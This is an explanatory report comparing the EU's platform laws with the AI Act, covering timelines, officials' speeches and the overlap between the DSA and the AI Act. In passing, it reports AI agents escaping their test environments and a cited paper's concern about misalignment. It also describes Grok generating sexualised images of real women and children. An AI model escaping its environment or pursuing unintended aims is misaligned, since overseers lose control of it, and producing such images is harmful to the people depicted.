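# What European Union officials said platform regulation taught them about regulating AI

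## When did Europe regulate platforms, and when did it regulate AI?

The European Union (EU) governs online platforms mainly through two 2022 laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and artificial intelligence (AI) through the AI Act of 2024. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter had been running for more than fourteen years when the European Commission proposed the platform laws. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton, the two commissioners who led digital policy from 2019, have said that Europe regulated platforms late and had to act sooner on AI.

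Anyone comparing the two efforts has to specify which dates they are using. An EU law has separate dates for its proposal, adoption and entry into force, and firms often don't have to comply until years after the last of these.

### How the EU makes and enforces a law

The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, then amend it and vote on it. Each settles its own position, then their negotiators agree on a common text. Newspapers tend to report this deal as the law passing, but the formal votes, the signatures and publication in the EU's Official Journal come months later. The DSA followed this order, according to the Council's *Timeline*. The Council fixed its position on 25 November 2021, reached a deal with Parliament on 23 April 2022, gave final approval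 on 4 October and signed on 19 October.

The EU legislates mainly through regulations, which bind firms directly in every member state, and directives, which set aims that each country must write into its own law. The DSA, the DMA and the AI Act are all regulations.

National authorities are responsible for most enforcement. Under the DSA, these are the Digital Services Coordinators, which each member state had to name by 17 February 2024 (Calvet-Bademunt and Barata, 2024, *Digital Services Act Roundup*). The Commission itself supervises the largest platforms and search engines, the firms covered by the DMA, and the makers of general-purpose AI models.

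### From the e-Commerce Directive to the platform laws

Before the DSA, the basic EU rules for online services came from the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, written when the typical internet company was a web host, an access provider or an online shop. A company that stored other people's material was not liable for illegal content it did not know about, as long as it removed the content promptly after learning of it. Governments could not order such companies to monitor everything their users uploaded.

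That left the platforms that came later to decide how users could report a post, whether to explain a removal, how to rank and recommend material, and whether to study the effects of any of this on the public. In the meantime, the EU passed narrower rules in areas including personal data, copyright and video-sharing services, and agreed voluntary codes with the platforms on hate speech and disinformation. But in *Democracy catches up with technology* (2020), the law firm Lewis Silkin still described the DSA as the first major update to the rules on content moderation since 2000.

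The European Commission proposed the DSA and the DMA together on 15 December 2020, the day it published *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2020). It reasoned that some very large platforms had become "quasi-public spaces" for information and trade and posed particular risks to users' rights and public participation (reproduced in ECC Finland's *Commission proposes new rules for digital platforms*).

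The DSA keeps the old exemption from liability and adds procedural duties. Hosting services must give users a way to report illegal content and must give reasons when they remove something. Platforms must also handle complaints about their decisions, label advertising and disclose the main criteria behind their recommendations. The strictest duties fall on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess the systemic risks they create once a year, such as effects on elections, fundamental rights or children, and take steps to reduce them. They must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

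The DMA addresses the market power of "gatekeepers", firms that control services other businesses depend on, such as app stores, search engines, marketplaces and social networks. The Commission had long pursued such firms through competition cases, which begin after the suspected abuse and can last for years. The DMA instead lists in advance what a gatekeeper must and must not do. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' or combine personal data from separate services without the user's consent.

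### What the AI Act covers

The AI Act sorts AI systems by how risky their use is, and has a separate chapter for the models those systems are built on. A model becomes a system when a company adds other components, such as a user interface. GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system.

The top category is banned uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

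Rules for high-risk systems make up the largest part of the Act. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can have one of the specific uses listed under eight sensitive areas, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan or controlling borders. It can also be a safety component in a product the EU already regulates, such as a surgical robot, or be such a product itself. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must set up risk management, check the quality of the data, build in logging and human oversight, and write instructions for the organisations that will use it. For most of the listed uses, the provider must also register the system in an EU database.

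Lighter transparency duties apply to systems that people might mistake for a human or whose output they might take for real. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI, and companies have had to label deepfakes and put machine-readable marks in generated content. The maximum fine for companies is €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026). All other AI systems have no obligations under the Act. While preparing its proposal, the Commission estimated that these would make up 85% of AI systems, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

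According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's 2021 proposal during the negotiations. Makers of these models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act treats the most capable models as a source of systemic risk, and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Makers of these most capable models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

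The duties on models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. During that year its AI Office, the unit in charge, held "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines on 2 August 2026. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

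### The Digital Omnibus and the postponement

The rules for high-risk systems were the core of the 2021 proposal, and they will be the last major part of the Act to apply. The 2024 text set their start at 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone both dates as part of a package to simplify digital law. Under that proposal, systems for analysing CVs, grading exams or assessing loan applications would not face the full rules until December 2027, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025).

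Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed those duties by sixteen months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by twelve months for products, to 2 August 2028.

The legislators' two reasons, given in the preamble, were that the technical standards were late and so were the national authorities. The standards matter because if a company follows them, its system is legally presumed to comply. The Commission had asked Europe's two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament briefing, the bodies missed their first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025. The first finished standard, on quality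 management, came out in October 2026.

The postponement also widens an exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them unless its maker significantly changes the design, and later units of the same design are also exempt. A hiring tool that goes on sale between January and November 2027 can therefore remain exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

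Besides moving dates, the Omnibus added the ninth ban, largely moved AI in machinery to the EU's separate machinery law, and replaced firms' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning about it. It did not change the start dates of the duties on general-purpose models or of the Commission's powers over them.

### The dates side by side

The DSA dates below come from the Council's timeline and from European Sources Online, which also covers the AI Act's passage. The later AI Act dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the 2026 changes.

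| Step | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| White Paper | none | 19 February 2020 |
| Commission proposal | 15 December 2020 | 21 April 2021 |
| Political deal | 23 April 2022 | 9 December 2023 |
| Signature | 19 October 2022 | 13 June 2024 |
| Entry into force | 16 November 2022 | 1 August 2024 |
| Duties begin | August 2023: largest services | 2 February 2025: first eight bans |
| | 17 February 2024: all services | 2 August 2025: general-purpose models |
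| | | 2 August 2026: transparency; Commission powers over models |
| | | 2 December 2027: high-risk, listed uses |
| | | 2 August 2028: high-risk, regulated products |

The Commission publishes a White Paper to set out options and invite comment before it drafts a law. Its White Paper on AI appeared ten months before it proposed the DSA, and it proposed the AI Act four months after the DSA, so the same Commission was working on both laws at once. When the DSA began to apply to the largest services depended on when the Commission designated them. It designated the first 19 on 25 April 2023, and they had four months to comply.

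The intervals that follow from these dates, in whole years and months, are:

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's launch (February 2004) | DSA proposal | 16 years 10 months |
| Twitter's public launch (July 2006) | DSA proposal | 14 years 5 months |
| AI Act proposal | ChatGPT's release (30 November 2022) | 1 year 7 months |
| ChatGPT's release | Duties on general-purpose models | 2 years 8 months |
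| DSA proposal | Duties on the largest services | 2 years 8 months |
| DSA proposal | Duties on all services | 3 years 2 months |
| AI Act proposal | First bans | 3 years 9 months |
| AI Act proposal | Duties on general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months |
| AI Act proposal | Commission powers over models | 5 years 3 months |
| AI Act proposal | High-risk duties, listed uses | 6 years 7 months |
| AI Act proposal | High-risk duties, regulated products | 7 years 3 months |

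Some of these figures depend on the starting point. Facebook began as a site for Harvard students and opened to the general public only in September 2006, a little over 14 years before the DSA proposal.

The AI Act took longer than the DSA both to pass and to apply. The DSA went from proposal to signature in 22 months, and the AI Act in almost 38. The DSA began to apply to the largest platforms nine months after it entered into force. The AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models after 12 months and will apply to the listed high-risk uses after 40, instead of the 24 originally planned.

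## What did Vestager, Breton and their successors say the lesson was?

Margrethe Vestager drew the comparison most directly. In 2024, when the AI Act was almost finished, she said that Europe had come too late to platforms and did not want to repeat the mistake with AI. Thierry Breton called for speed on AI many times, but his main arguments were legal certainty for companies and safety for users. In September 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for slower development of the most advanced models, and the Commission proposed a law covering both social media and AI companions. Published accounts of her speech do not show her comparing the history of platform regulation with that of AI.

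### Vestager's speech at Princeton

Vestager, a Danish politician, ran EU competition policy from 2014 to 2024 and was also the Commission's executive vice-president for digital affairs from 2019. On 9 April 2024 she spoke at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which J. Robert Oppenheimer led after the Second World War. She argued that digital technologies, like the atomic bomb, change the world instead of just adding something to it (Vestager, 2024, *Speech by Executive Vice President Vestager on technology and politics*).

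Vestager's account of platforms begins with the web of the 1990s and its promise of open access to knowledge. A few companies then organised it for billions of people, and gained power and control as more of daily life passed through their services. Conversation moved into private chats and personal feeds. Algorithms pushed posts to millions because they were "emotionally viral", whether or not they were true. She feared that people would no longer share the same facts and would lose trust in anyone outside their own group.

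She said markets had followed a similar course. Platforms that had once only connected buyers and sellers started offering their own services on the same sites, and became "the player and the referee". Someone searching Google for a flight from Brussels to New York would see Google Flights first. The Commission had learned from years of competition cases, three of them against Google, that big companies seek more power online just as they do offline.

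The DSA and the DMA were Europe's response, but Vestager said, "I think we probably came to this problem too late." She said the EU was now trying to reverse harms that had become entrenched. AI was the one area where it did not want to repeat that mistake, and there "we acted early on".

The argument for regulating early depends on the claim that harms become entrenched. If regulators could undo the harms just as easily later, they would lose little by waiting. Vestager's market examples give a reason why they can't. Once a platform has locked users into its services, smaller rivals lose their chance to grow, and a later rule has to reopen a closed market. She gave no comparable explanation for the harms to democracy, and no measurements of either kind of harm.

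On AI, she started with how fast it had spread. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in 60 days, while Instagram took more than two years. She did not say what this means for lawmakers, but an EU law takes years to pass and apply, so a product that spreads this fast can be in general use long before any law written in response to it. ChatGPT's growth cannot explain why the Commission proposed the AI Act, because the proposal came before ChatGPT.

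Vestager then argued that whether someone gets a mortgage, a university place or the right medical treatment is "existential" for that person, and that the debate about AI's threat to humanity should not distract from this. These examples are close to the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, but they have little in common with the platform harms she had just described, which were to public debate and competition. So the platform experience taught her when to regulate, but did little to identify which uses of AI needed rules.

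Near the end of her speech, Vestager compared the moment with the early years of nuclear governance. Around 1955, she said, governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency to promote safe and peaceful uses of nuclear technology, which prepared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. She said, "When it comes to digital, this is our 1955." Axios' *AI is repeating A-bomb's story, says EU tech overseer*, based on an interview after the speech, dates the agency to 1957. The comparison is a better argument for international agreement than for acting early. By 1955 the United States had dropped atomic bombs on two cities and the Soviet Union had built its own, so governments were responding to a danger they had already seen. Vestager did want international agreement, and she hoped that AI rules would eventually include governments with which Europe fundamentally disagrees.

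She also rejected the "old cliché" that regulation works against innovation. "We regulate technology because we want people and businesses to embrace it," she said. She argued that when laws reduce the risks and open up closed markets, people come to trust the technology, and companies and governments then invest in it. In the interview with Axios, she blamed Europe's shortage of large technology companies on its incomplete capital market and, for AI start-ups, on trouble getting chips and computing power. She gave no example in the speech of a law that had increased the use of a technology. Nobody can test her prediction on the AI Act's high-risk rules until they start to apply in December 2027.

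### The competition version

Seven weeks earlier, on 19 February 2024, Vestager had given a more cautious version of the lesson at a Brussels event on AI and competition. In the speech, published as the European Commission's *Making Artificial Intelligence Available to All* (2024), she looked back at Web 2.0, the wave of social networks, marketplaces and video sites that began in the early 2000s. She said it was good for competition at first, as new services appeared, choice grew and quality improved. The problems came later, and the need to act became clear only around 2014.

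She said that if AI followed the same history, authorities should phase in competition control as the market grew, responding faster than they had to Web 2.0 but still leaving time for the benefits of disruption.

Europe's delay is also shorter if it is counted from 2014, her date for when the need was clear, instead of from Facebook's launch. The Commission proposed the DMA about six years after that date, and gatekeepers had to comply after about ten, in March 2024.

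Georg Riekeles of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, gave a similar figure. In December 2023 he told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the DSA and DMA were "formidable" but "coming 10 years late". He blamed the belief that the internet would bring democracy by itself, which had helped convince lawmakers that the industry could regulate itself. He said that most jurisdictions were now choosing voluntary solutions for AI too, and that technology companies were lobbying for them.

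Vestager doubted that AI would repeat the history of Web 2.0, and gave three reasons:

- **Incumbents.** The founders of Twitter, Facebook and YouTube were pioneers with plenty of open ground. Many of the main companies in AI already have power in several of the markets where it is likely to matter.
- **Foresight.** Two decades ago almost nobody predicted how much social media would change the world, and even its founders were surprised. With AI, there is already a consensus that it will change how people work, learn, buy and think.
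- **Barriers to entry.** Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, depend on huge amounts of data, cloud capacity and chips, and the largest companies can also hire the best people. Vestager did not expect a handful of college drop-outs to outperform Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which she called Microsoft's partner.

The points about incumbents and barriers to entry are good reasons to act sooner. The case for phasing in controls gradually depends on an early period in which many new companies compete, and a market that starts out concentrated may never have one. The point about foresight is weaker, because people can agree that AI will be transformative without knowing which business practices will cause harm. Vestager herself said that big questions remained about intellectual property, ethical use and the areas where AI should never be used.

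She also listed three lessons from the Commission's experience with digital markets. The first was that authorities have the greatest impact when they work together, communicate clearly and act early. The second was that digital markets affect the economy in unexpected ways, so officials have to look at whole ecosystems of connected services, take account of AI when they assess mergers, and consider whether algorithms could collude. The third was that competition policy and digital regulation have to complement each other, as they do under the DMA. Vestager did not propose a new competition law for AI. The Commission was still collecting evidence through a call for contributions on competition in generative AI, open until 11 March.

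### Breton's case for speed

Breton, a former French finance minister and head of the technology company Atos, was internal market commissioner from 2019 until he resigned in September 2024. His department worked on both the DSA and the AI Act.

In May 2023, while the AI Act was still being negotiated, Breton met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in Brussels. The two agreed to work with other AI developers on a voluntary "AI Pact", because they could not "afford to wait" until the law applied. Liboreiro reported in *'We can't afford to wait'* that the law could take up to three years to apply in full and that the pact's details were still unclear. Breton told members of the European Parliament that the pact might include labelling AI systems, and that Europe had to manage the urgency without slowing innovation.

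The AI Pact was meant to prepare companies for a binding law that was already on its way, whereas the EU's earlier voluntary codes for platforms had operated for years without a law like the DSA behind them.

A month later, Breton (2023) compared AI with the car in *Artificial intelligence*. He wrote that people first discovered a wonderful source of freedom, and then accidents led society to introduce road safety rules. Taken literally, this describes regulation that follows harm, which is what Vestager regretted about platforms. But Breton also used cars to illustrate regulation in advance. A medical AI system would need certification before use, a bit like a car model that needs approval before it goes on the road. He opposed pausing AI development and wanted Europe to act quickly to exploit the advances while controlling the risks. He mentioned start-ups several times and said they needed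 the legal certainty that regulation would give them.

Breton came closest to Vestager's argument in *Building European Resilience in the Digital Age*, a speech at the Tallinn Digital Summit in September 2023, the day before the Commission named the first DMA gatekeepers. He said that the last major EU digital law dated from 2000 and that it was "high time to update our rules of the game". Platforms, he said, would no longer behave in Europe "like they are too big to care". He added that Europe had "decided to act quickly" on AI.

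Breton discussed the overdue platform rules and the quick AI rules in the same speech, but he did not give one as the reason for the other. He said the AI rules would help start-ups use the technology while protecting citizens. The one lesson he drew from a missed opportunity was about industry. He said Europe had missed the personal data revolution ten years earlier and would not miss the coming wave of industrial data.

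When negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, Breton (2023), in *The European AI Act is here!*, called it a "launchpad" for European start-ups and researchers. He said some companies, backed by countries outside the EU, had tried to discourage the Commission because they knew that whoever sets rules first has an advantage in setting the global standard. Breton's reason for regulating early was competition between regulators, whereas Vestager wanted to prevent harms from becoming entrenched.

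In the first of two later hearings in the French National Assembly, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Thierry Breton* (2024), Breton again said that Europe had missed the first data revolution. He blamed its divided market for its failure to produce companies like Google and Facebook. Facebook could immediately reach a single American market of 330 million consumers, he said, while Europe had 27 digital markets and 27 regulators. His remedy was a single European market with the same rules for everyone.

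He developed this in the second hearing, on 15 April 2026, before an inquiry into France's digital dependence. According to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Thierry Breton* (2026), he warned that the technology giants were trying to repeat with Europe's industrial data what they had done with personal data ("bis repetita", the same thing again). He defended the AI Act as a risk-based framework that would give people safety and trust. He also said Europe had learned that large technology companies took advantage of fragmented regulation by settling in the most accommodating member states, notably Ireland. The newer laws apply the same rules everywhere.

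By then he complained mainly about enforcement. He regretted that the EU had not applied its digital laws faster, and said that proper use of the DSA could resolve the debate over age limits on social media. Companies' lawyers exploit the DSA's lack of a time limit for investigations, and he wanted legislators to add one. He called X's €120 million fine under the DSA tiny for companies worth hundreds of billions. He said the proposed Digital Omnibus would reopen laws sooner than he had ever seen legislators do, before anyone could measure the laws' first effects.

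Breton said that the platform rules were overdue and that Europe had to move quickly on AI. He did not say in any of these speeches, statements or testimony that Europe acted early on AI because it had acted late on platforms.

### Did the lesson come before the AI Act?

The Commission proposed the AI Act only four months after it proposed the DSA, before the DSA applied to any platform. These dates don't fit the sequence that Vestager's words "this time, we acted early on" suggest, in which Europe regulated platforms, realised it had come too late and then turned to AI.

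So the officials drafting the AI Act could learn from two decades under the e-Commerce Directive, the voluntary codes and competition cases, but not from the DSA in operation. They could see from this experience that Europe had waited too long to regulate platforms, but they could not tell whether duties like those in the DSA would work.

It is less clear whether the lesson influenced the Commission in 2020 and 2021, because the explanations of the AI proposal quoted here came later. Breton said in June 2023 that the proposal aimed to encourage innovation and limit risks, and he testified to the Assemblée nationale in 2024 that the Commission had based it only on risk. He did not mention platforms as a reason either time.

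In the same speech, Vestager said that Europe did not want to repeat its mistake with platforms, but she explained the 2021 proposal itself by the need to control AI's risks to people. Her two speeches came after the political deal on the AI Act, too late for the lesson to shape the proposal, though it could still help justify the law. They cannot show what officials said in 2020 and 2021. Experience with platforms may well have influenced the Act, since the Commission prepared both laws together.

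"Early" also describes only part of the Act, because the EU added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Breton said in his December 2023 statement that consumer applications of AI had not existed in 2019 and then quickly gained a vast number of users, and that legislators had adjusted the proposal. ChatGPT, Vestager's example of how fast AI spreads, was already in wide use when the EU agreed the rules for the models behind it.

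### Von der Leyen's 2026 address and the EU Kids Act

Von der Leyen has led the Commission since 2019. After Vestager and Breton left, Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish politician, became the commissioner in charge of technology. By September 2026 the debate had moved from whether to write AI rules to how fast the most advanced models should develop.

In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, von der Leyen called on Europe to "pace the frontier". Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, reported that she warned of hacking on an unprecedented scale and of growing dangers from models that improve themselves. She cited recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments, and company heads who were calling for a slowdown. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said. She described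 the AI Act as a crucial part of the guardrails.

This was a clear change from June 2023, when Breton said it was not the time to press the pause button. But von der Leyen did not announce a new law on frontier models. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of the speech, lists a meeting with the main AI companies to discuss how Europe can support the industry's own efforts. It also lists work with other countries on evaluating models and giving early warning of risks.

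In a separate part of the speech, on children and social media, von der Leyen described "a great capture of our children", meaning their attention, focus and minds. She announced the EU Kids Act, which the Commission proposed the next day. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* gives the law's full title as "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy". The law aims to protect minors from both risky digital services and AI systems.

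The proposal would bar children under 13 from social media, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026). Those between 13 and 15 could have only limited accounts, set up through a parent's or guardian's account, and could use them for at most an hour a day. Services would have to restrict infinite scrolling and night-time notifications for minors. AI companions and chatbots would be off by default for minors, and could not simulate personal relationships in ways that might create emotional dependency. Presenting the proposal with von der Leyen, Virkkunen said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

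The Commission's summary puts AI and social media under separate headings and does not compare them. Von der Leyen supported her call on frontier AI with recent incidents and warnings from developers. Soares and Jahangir do not report her saying that Europe must act on AI because it was late on platforms.

The Kids Act would regulate AI companions alongside social media. Authorities would enforce it through the existing enforcement systems of the DSA and the AI Act, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Very large platforms would also have to prove that their services are safe for children and submit compliance plans for independent audit before launching relevant features. This duty is closer to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems than to the DSA's yearly assessments of services already in use. Parliament and the Council must still agree to the proposal.

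## How do the AI Act and the Digital Services Act fit together?

The DSA governs services that spread information, such as social networks and search engines. The AI Act governs AI systems and models as products, much as other EU laws govern machinery or medical devices. A chatbot can fall under both if it is part of a large platform or searches the web. The Commission is working out how the two laws overlap for Grok, the chatbot built into X, and for ChatGPT, which it designated as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026.

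EU legislators signed the DSA six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they wrote its definitions without popular chatbots in mind. They could have settled the question in the AI Act, but they dealt with it mainly in one short provision on liability and a few paragraphs of the preamble.

### Platform methods and product methods

The AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models resemble the DSA's rules for the largest platforms. Under both, the company has to assess the risks it creates and choose measures to reduce them, and the Commission checks the result. *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* (Calvet-Bademunt and Barata, 2024) points out that the AI Office, which does the checking under the AI Act, belongs to the directorate-general that enforces the DSA. Both laws also rely on codes that companies can sign to show how they comply. The DSA's code on disinformation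 began as a voluntary agreement with the platforms, and the AI Act has a code of practice for makers of general-purpose models.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come from product safety law. A manufacturer of lifts or toys has to check its product against legal requirements before selling it, usually by following technical standards, and then puts the CE mark on it. The AI Act applies this method to hiring tools and credit scoring. A study for the European Parliament, summarised in MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem*, found that the method does not transfer easily to fundamental rights, which call for more qualitative judgements that depend on context. For example, whether a hiring tool treats people fairly depends partly on who applies and how the employer uses the scores.

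The two methods also apply at different times. Product rules apply before sale, whereas a very large platform assesses its running service every year and before adding a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

A platform that uses AI to rank or moderate posts may have to describe the same system twice, in plain terms for users under the DSA and in technical documentation under the AI Act. The Parliament study warned of duplicated work and inconsistent disclosures. In a November 2025 report, the Commission concluded that the DSA and related laws mostly reinforce each other, but it listed the AI Act among the laws most often linked to overlaps.

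### Two meanings of systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" means different things in the two laws. The DSA does not define it but lists four groups of risk in Article 34. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and it must be able to spread through the products built on the model.

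| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | Design, operation and use of a service | Capabilities of a model |
| Trigger | 45 million average monthly users in the EU, followed by designation | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 training operations; the Commission can also designate a model |
| Harms covered | Illegal content; fundamental rights; civic debate, elections and public security; gender-based violence, health and minors | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole |
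| Main duties | Risk assessment and mitigation, independent audits, data for researchers | Model evaluation and adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The DSA's threshold measures audience size, the AI Act's measures computing power as a stand-in for capability, and neither measures harm. The gaming platform Roblox entered the DSA's top tier with 46.6 million users, regardless of how capable its AI was. A model sold only to businesses could exceed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations with hardly any public audience.

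*The Regulatory Interplay Between the AI Act and the DSA* (Karathanasis, 2025) argues that this leaves some model risks outside the DSA. Its examples are misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and capabilities that help people cause harm. The DSA's focus on large services is a poor fit for harmful capabilities, because a model that gives one person usable instructions for a weapon is dangerous even if nobody else sees the answer. The paper also argues that vague terms in both laws push companies, especially small ones, into costly and excessive assessments. This is less convincing for the systemic-risk duties, since few small companies have 45 million users or train models large enough to trigger those duties.

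The DSA's maximum fine also falls between two of the AI Act's. On 3 December 2026, in a case about scam advertisements, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) again gave the DSA's ceiling as 6% of turnover. The AI Act's ceiling is 7% or €35 million for using a banned practice, and 3% or €15 million for breaching the duties on general-purpose models. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face up to €1.2 billion under the DSA, €1.4 billion for a banned practice and €600 million for breaching the model duties.

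### The provisions that connect the laws

Article 2(5) of the AI Act does not change the DSA's liability rules for intermediaries. A platform that hosts a user's AI-generated image has the same protection from liability as it does for any other upload. The article does not settle whether a chatbot's own answer counts as content from a user.

Recital 118 in the AI Act's preamble, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118 AI Act and Digital Services Act when embedding AI models*, covers AI systems or models embedded in a very large platform or search engine. These come under the DSA's risk-management framework, so the "corresponding obligations" of the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge and are identified in the model.

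Suppose a search company builds its own model into its search engine. If the company has already assessed under the DSA how the model's answers might mislead voters, it should not have to repeat that work for the AI Act. But it may need a separate assessment under that Act if tests then show that the model can help users break into computer networks.

The presumption has several weak points:

- Recitals guide the reading of a law but cannot create an exemption on their own, and no article of the AI Act repeats this one.
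- The recital does not list the corresponding obligations. Protecting a model against theft, for example, has no obvious counterpart in the DSA.
- A platform may license its model from another company, which sells the same model elsewhere. The platform's assessment says little about those other uses.
- Read literally, the presumption applies because the platform is subject to the DSA's framework, whether or not it has followed it. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata read it as requiring compliance, which makes more sense, since a company could otherwise escape one law while ignoring the other.

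Recital 119 of the AI Act calls for a technology-neutral reading of the DSA. It gives the example of a chatbot, which can be an online search engine "to the extent that" it searches, in principle, all websites and works the results into a single answer. The phrase supports treating ChatGPT's web search as a search engine, but it also suggests that ChatGPT's other functions may not qualify.

Recitals 120 and 136 link the AI Act's transparency rules to the DSA. If AI companies mark generated images and text, platforms can detect this content more easily and reduce the risk of disinformation during elections. Under Recital 136, a label does not decide whether content is legal, so platforms must still handle reports of an illegal deepfake that carries the correct label.

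### Why social media algorithms are not high-risk AI

In June 2023 Parliament tried to bring the two laws much closer together. *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Parliament's negotiating position classed recommendation systems on very large social media platforms as high-risk, alongside AI used in recruitment and robot-assisted surgery. Those platforms would have had to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements for the algorithms they use to recommend users' posts.

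The amendment was dropped during negotiations with the Council. The final list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, but has no entry for social media recommendations. Most recommendation systems now fall into the AI Act's minimal-risk category, according to an analysis by the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (CMPF) in Florence. The Act's ban on manipulative techniques might still apply to some of them. Otherwise the DSA still governs them, and it also requires the largest platforms to offer an option that does not use profiling.

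Vestager blamed the damage platforms had done to public debate on algorithms that spread emotional posts to millions. The AI Act left most of those algorithms to the Digital Services Act, so it did little to correct the mistake she said it was meant to avoid repeating. CMPF suggests that the Commission reconsider and class these algorithms as high-risk.

### Grok on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it produced sexualised images of women and children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of images amounting to child sexual abuse material at at least 23,000, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

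On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened a formal case against X, which it had already designated as a very large online platform. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before launching them, as the DSA requires for features with a critical impact.

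The Commission can apply the DSA to X more easily than to Grok because Grok has no designation of its own. It can use Article 34 to reach the chatbot, since that article requires a platform to assess its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". The DSA does not define a related system, but Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, argues that Grok probably qualifies. Users can open Grok from a tab on X and post its images directly, and a public account, @grok, answers them in their threads. Grok's developer, xAI, bought X in March 2025, and Elon Musk announced that the two would combine their data, models and staff. If Grok is a related system, X may have to change the chatbot and its underlying model, as well as remove the images from the platform.

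The argument is strongest for the @grok account, which posts in public. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata argued in 2024 that chatbots for one-to-one use on a platform would in principle fall outside the DSA rules for the main service, much like private messages. Grok's separate website and app are harder still to cover under X's designation, though they can make the same images. The AI Act's new ban on "nudification" systems applies to the AI system itself, wherever people use it.

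X had left Grok out of its risk assessments. Vergnolle found no mention of it as a risk in the company's three annual reports, and one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She distinguishes three variants of Grok and concludes that X should have assessed it either as part of the platform or as a related system. The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December 2026. Its decision could show how far a platform may choose what to assess, and whether recital 118's presumption can apply to a model that the platform never examined.

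### ChatGPT as a search engine

ChatGPT was not part of any designated platform, so the Commission had to find a category for the service. It relied on the user numbers the companies had declared, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, up from 120.4 million in the six months to 30 September 2025. Before the designation, the only services in ChatGPT's category were Google Search, with 364 million users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

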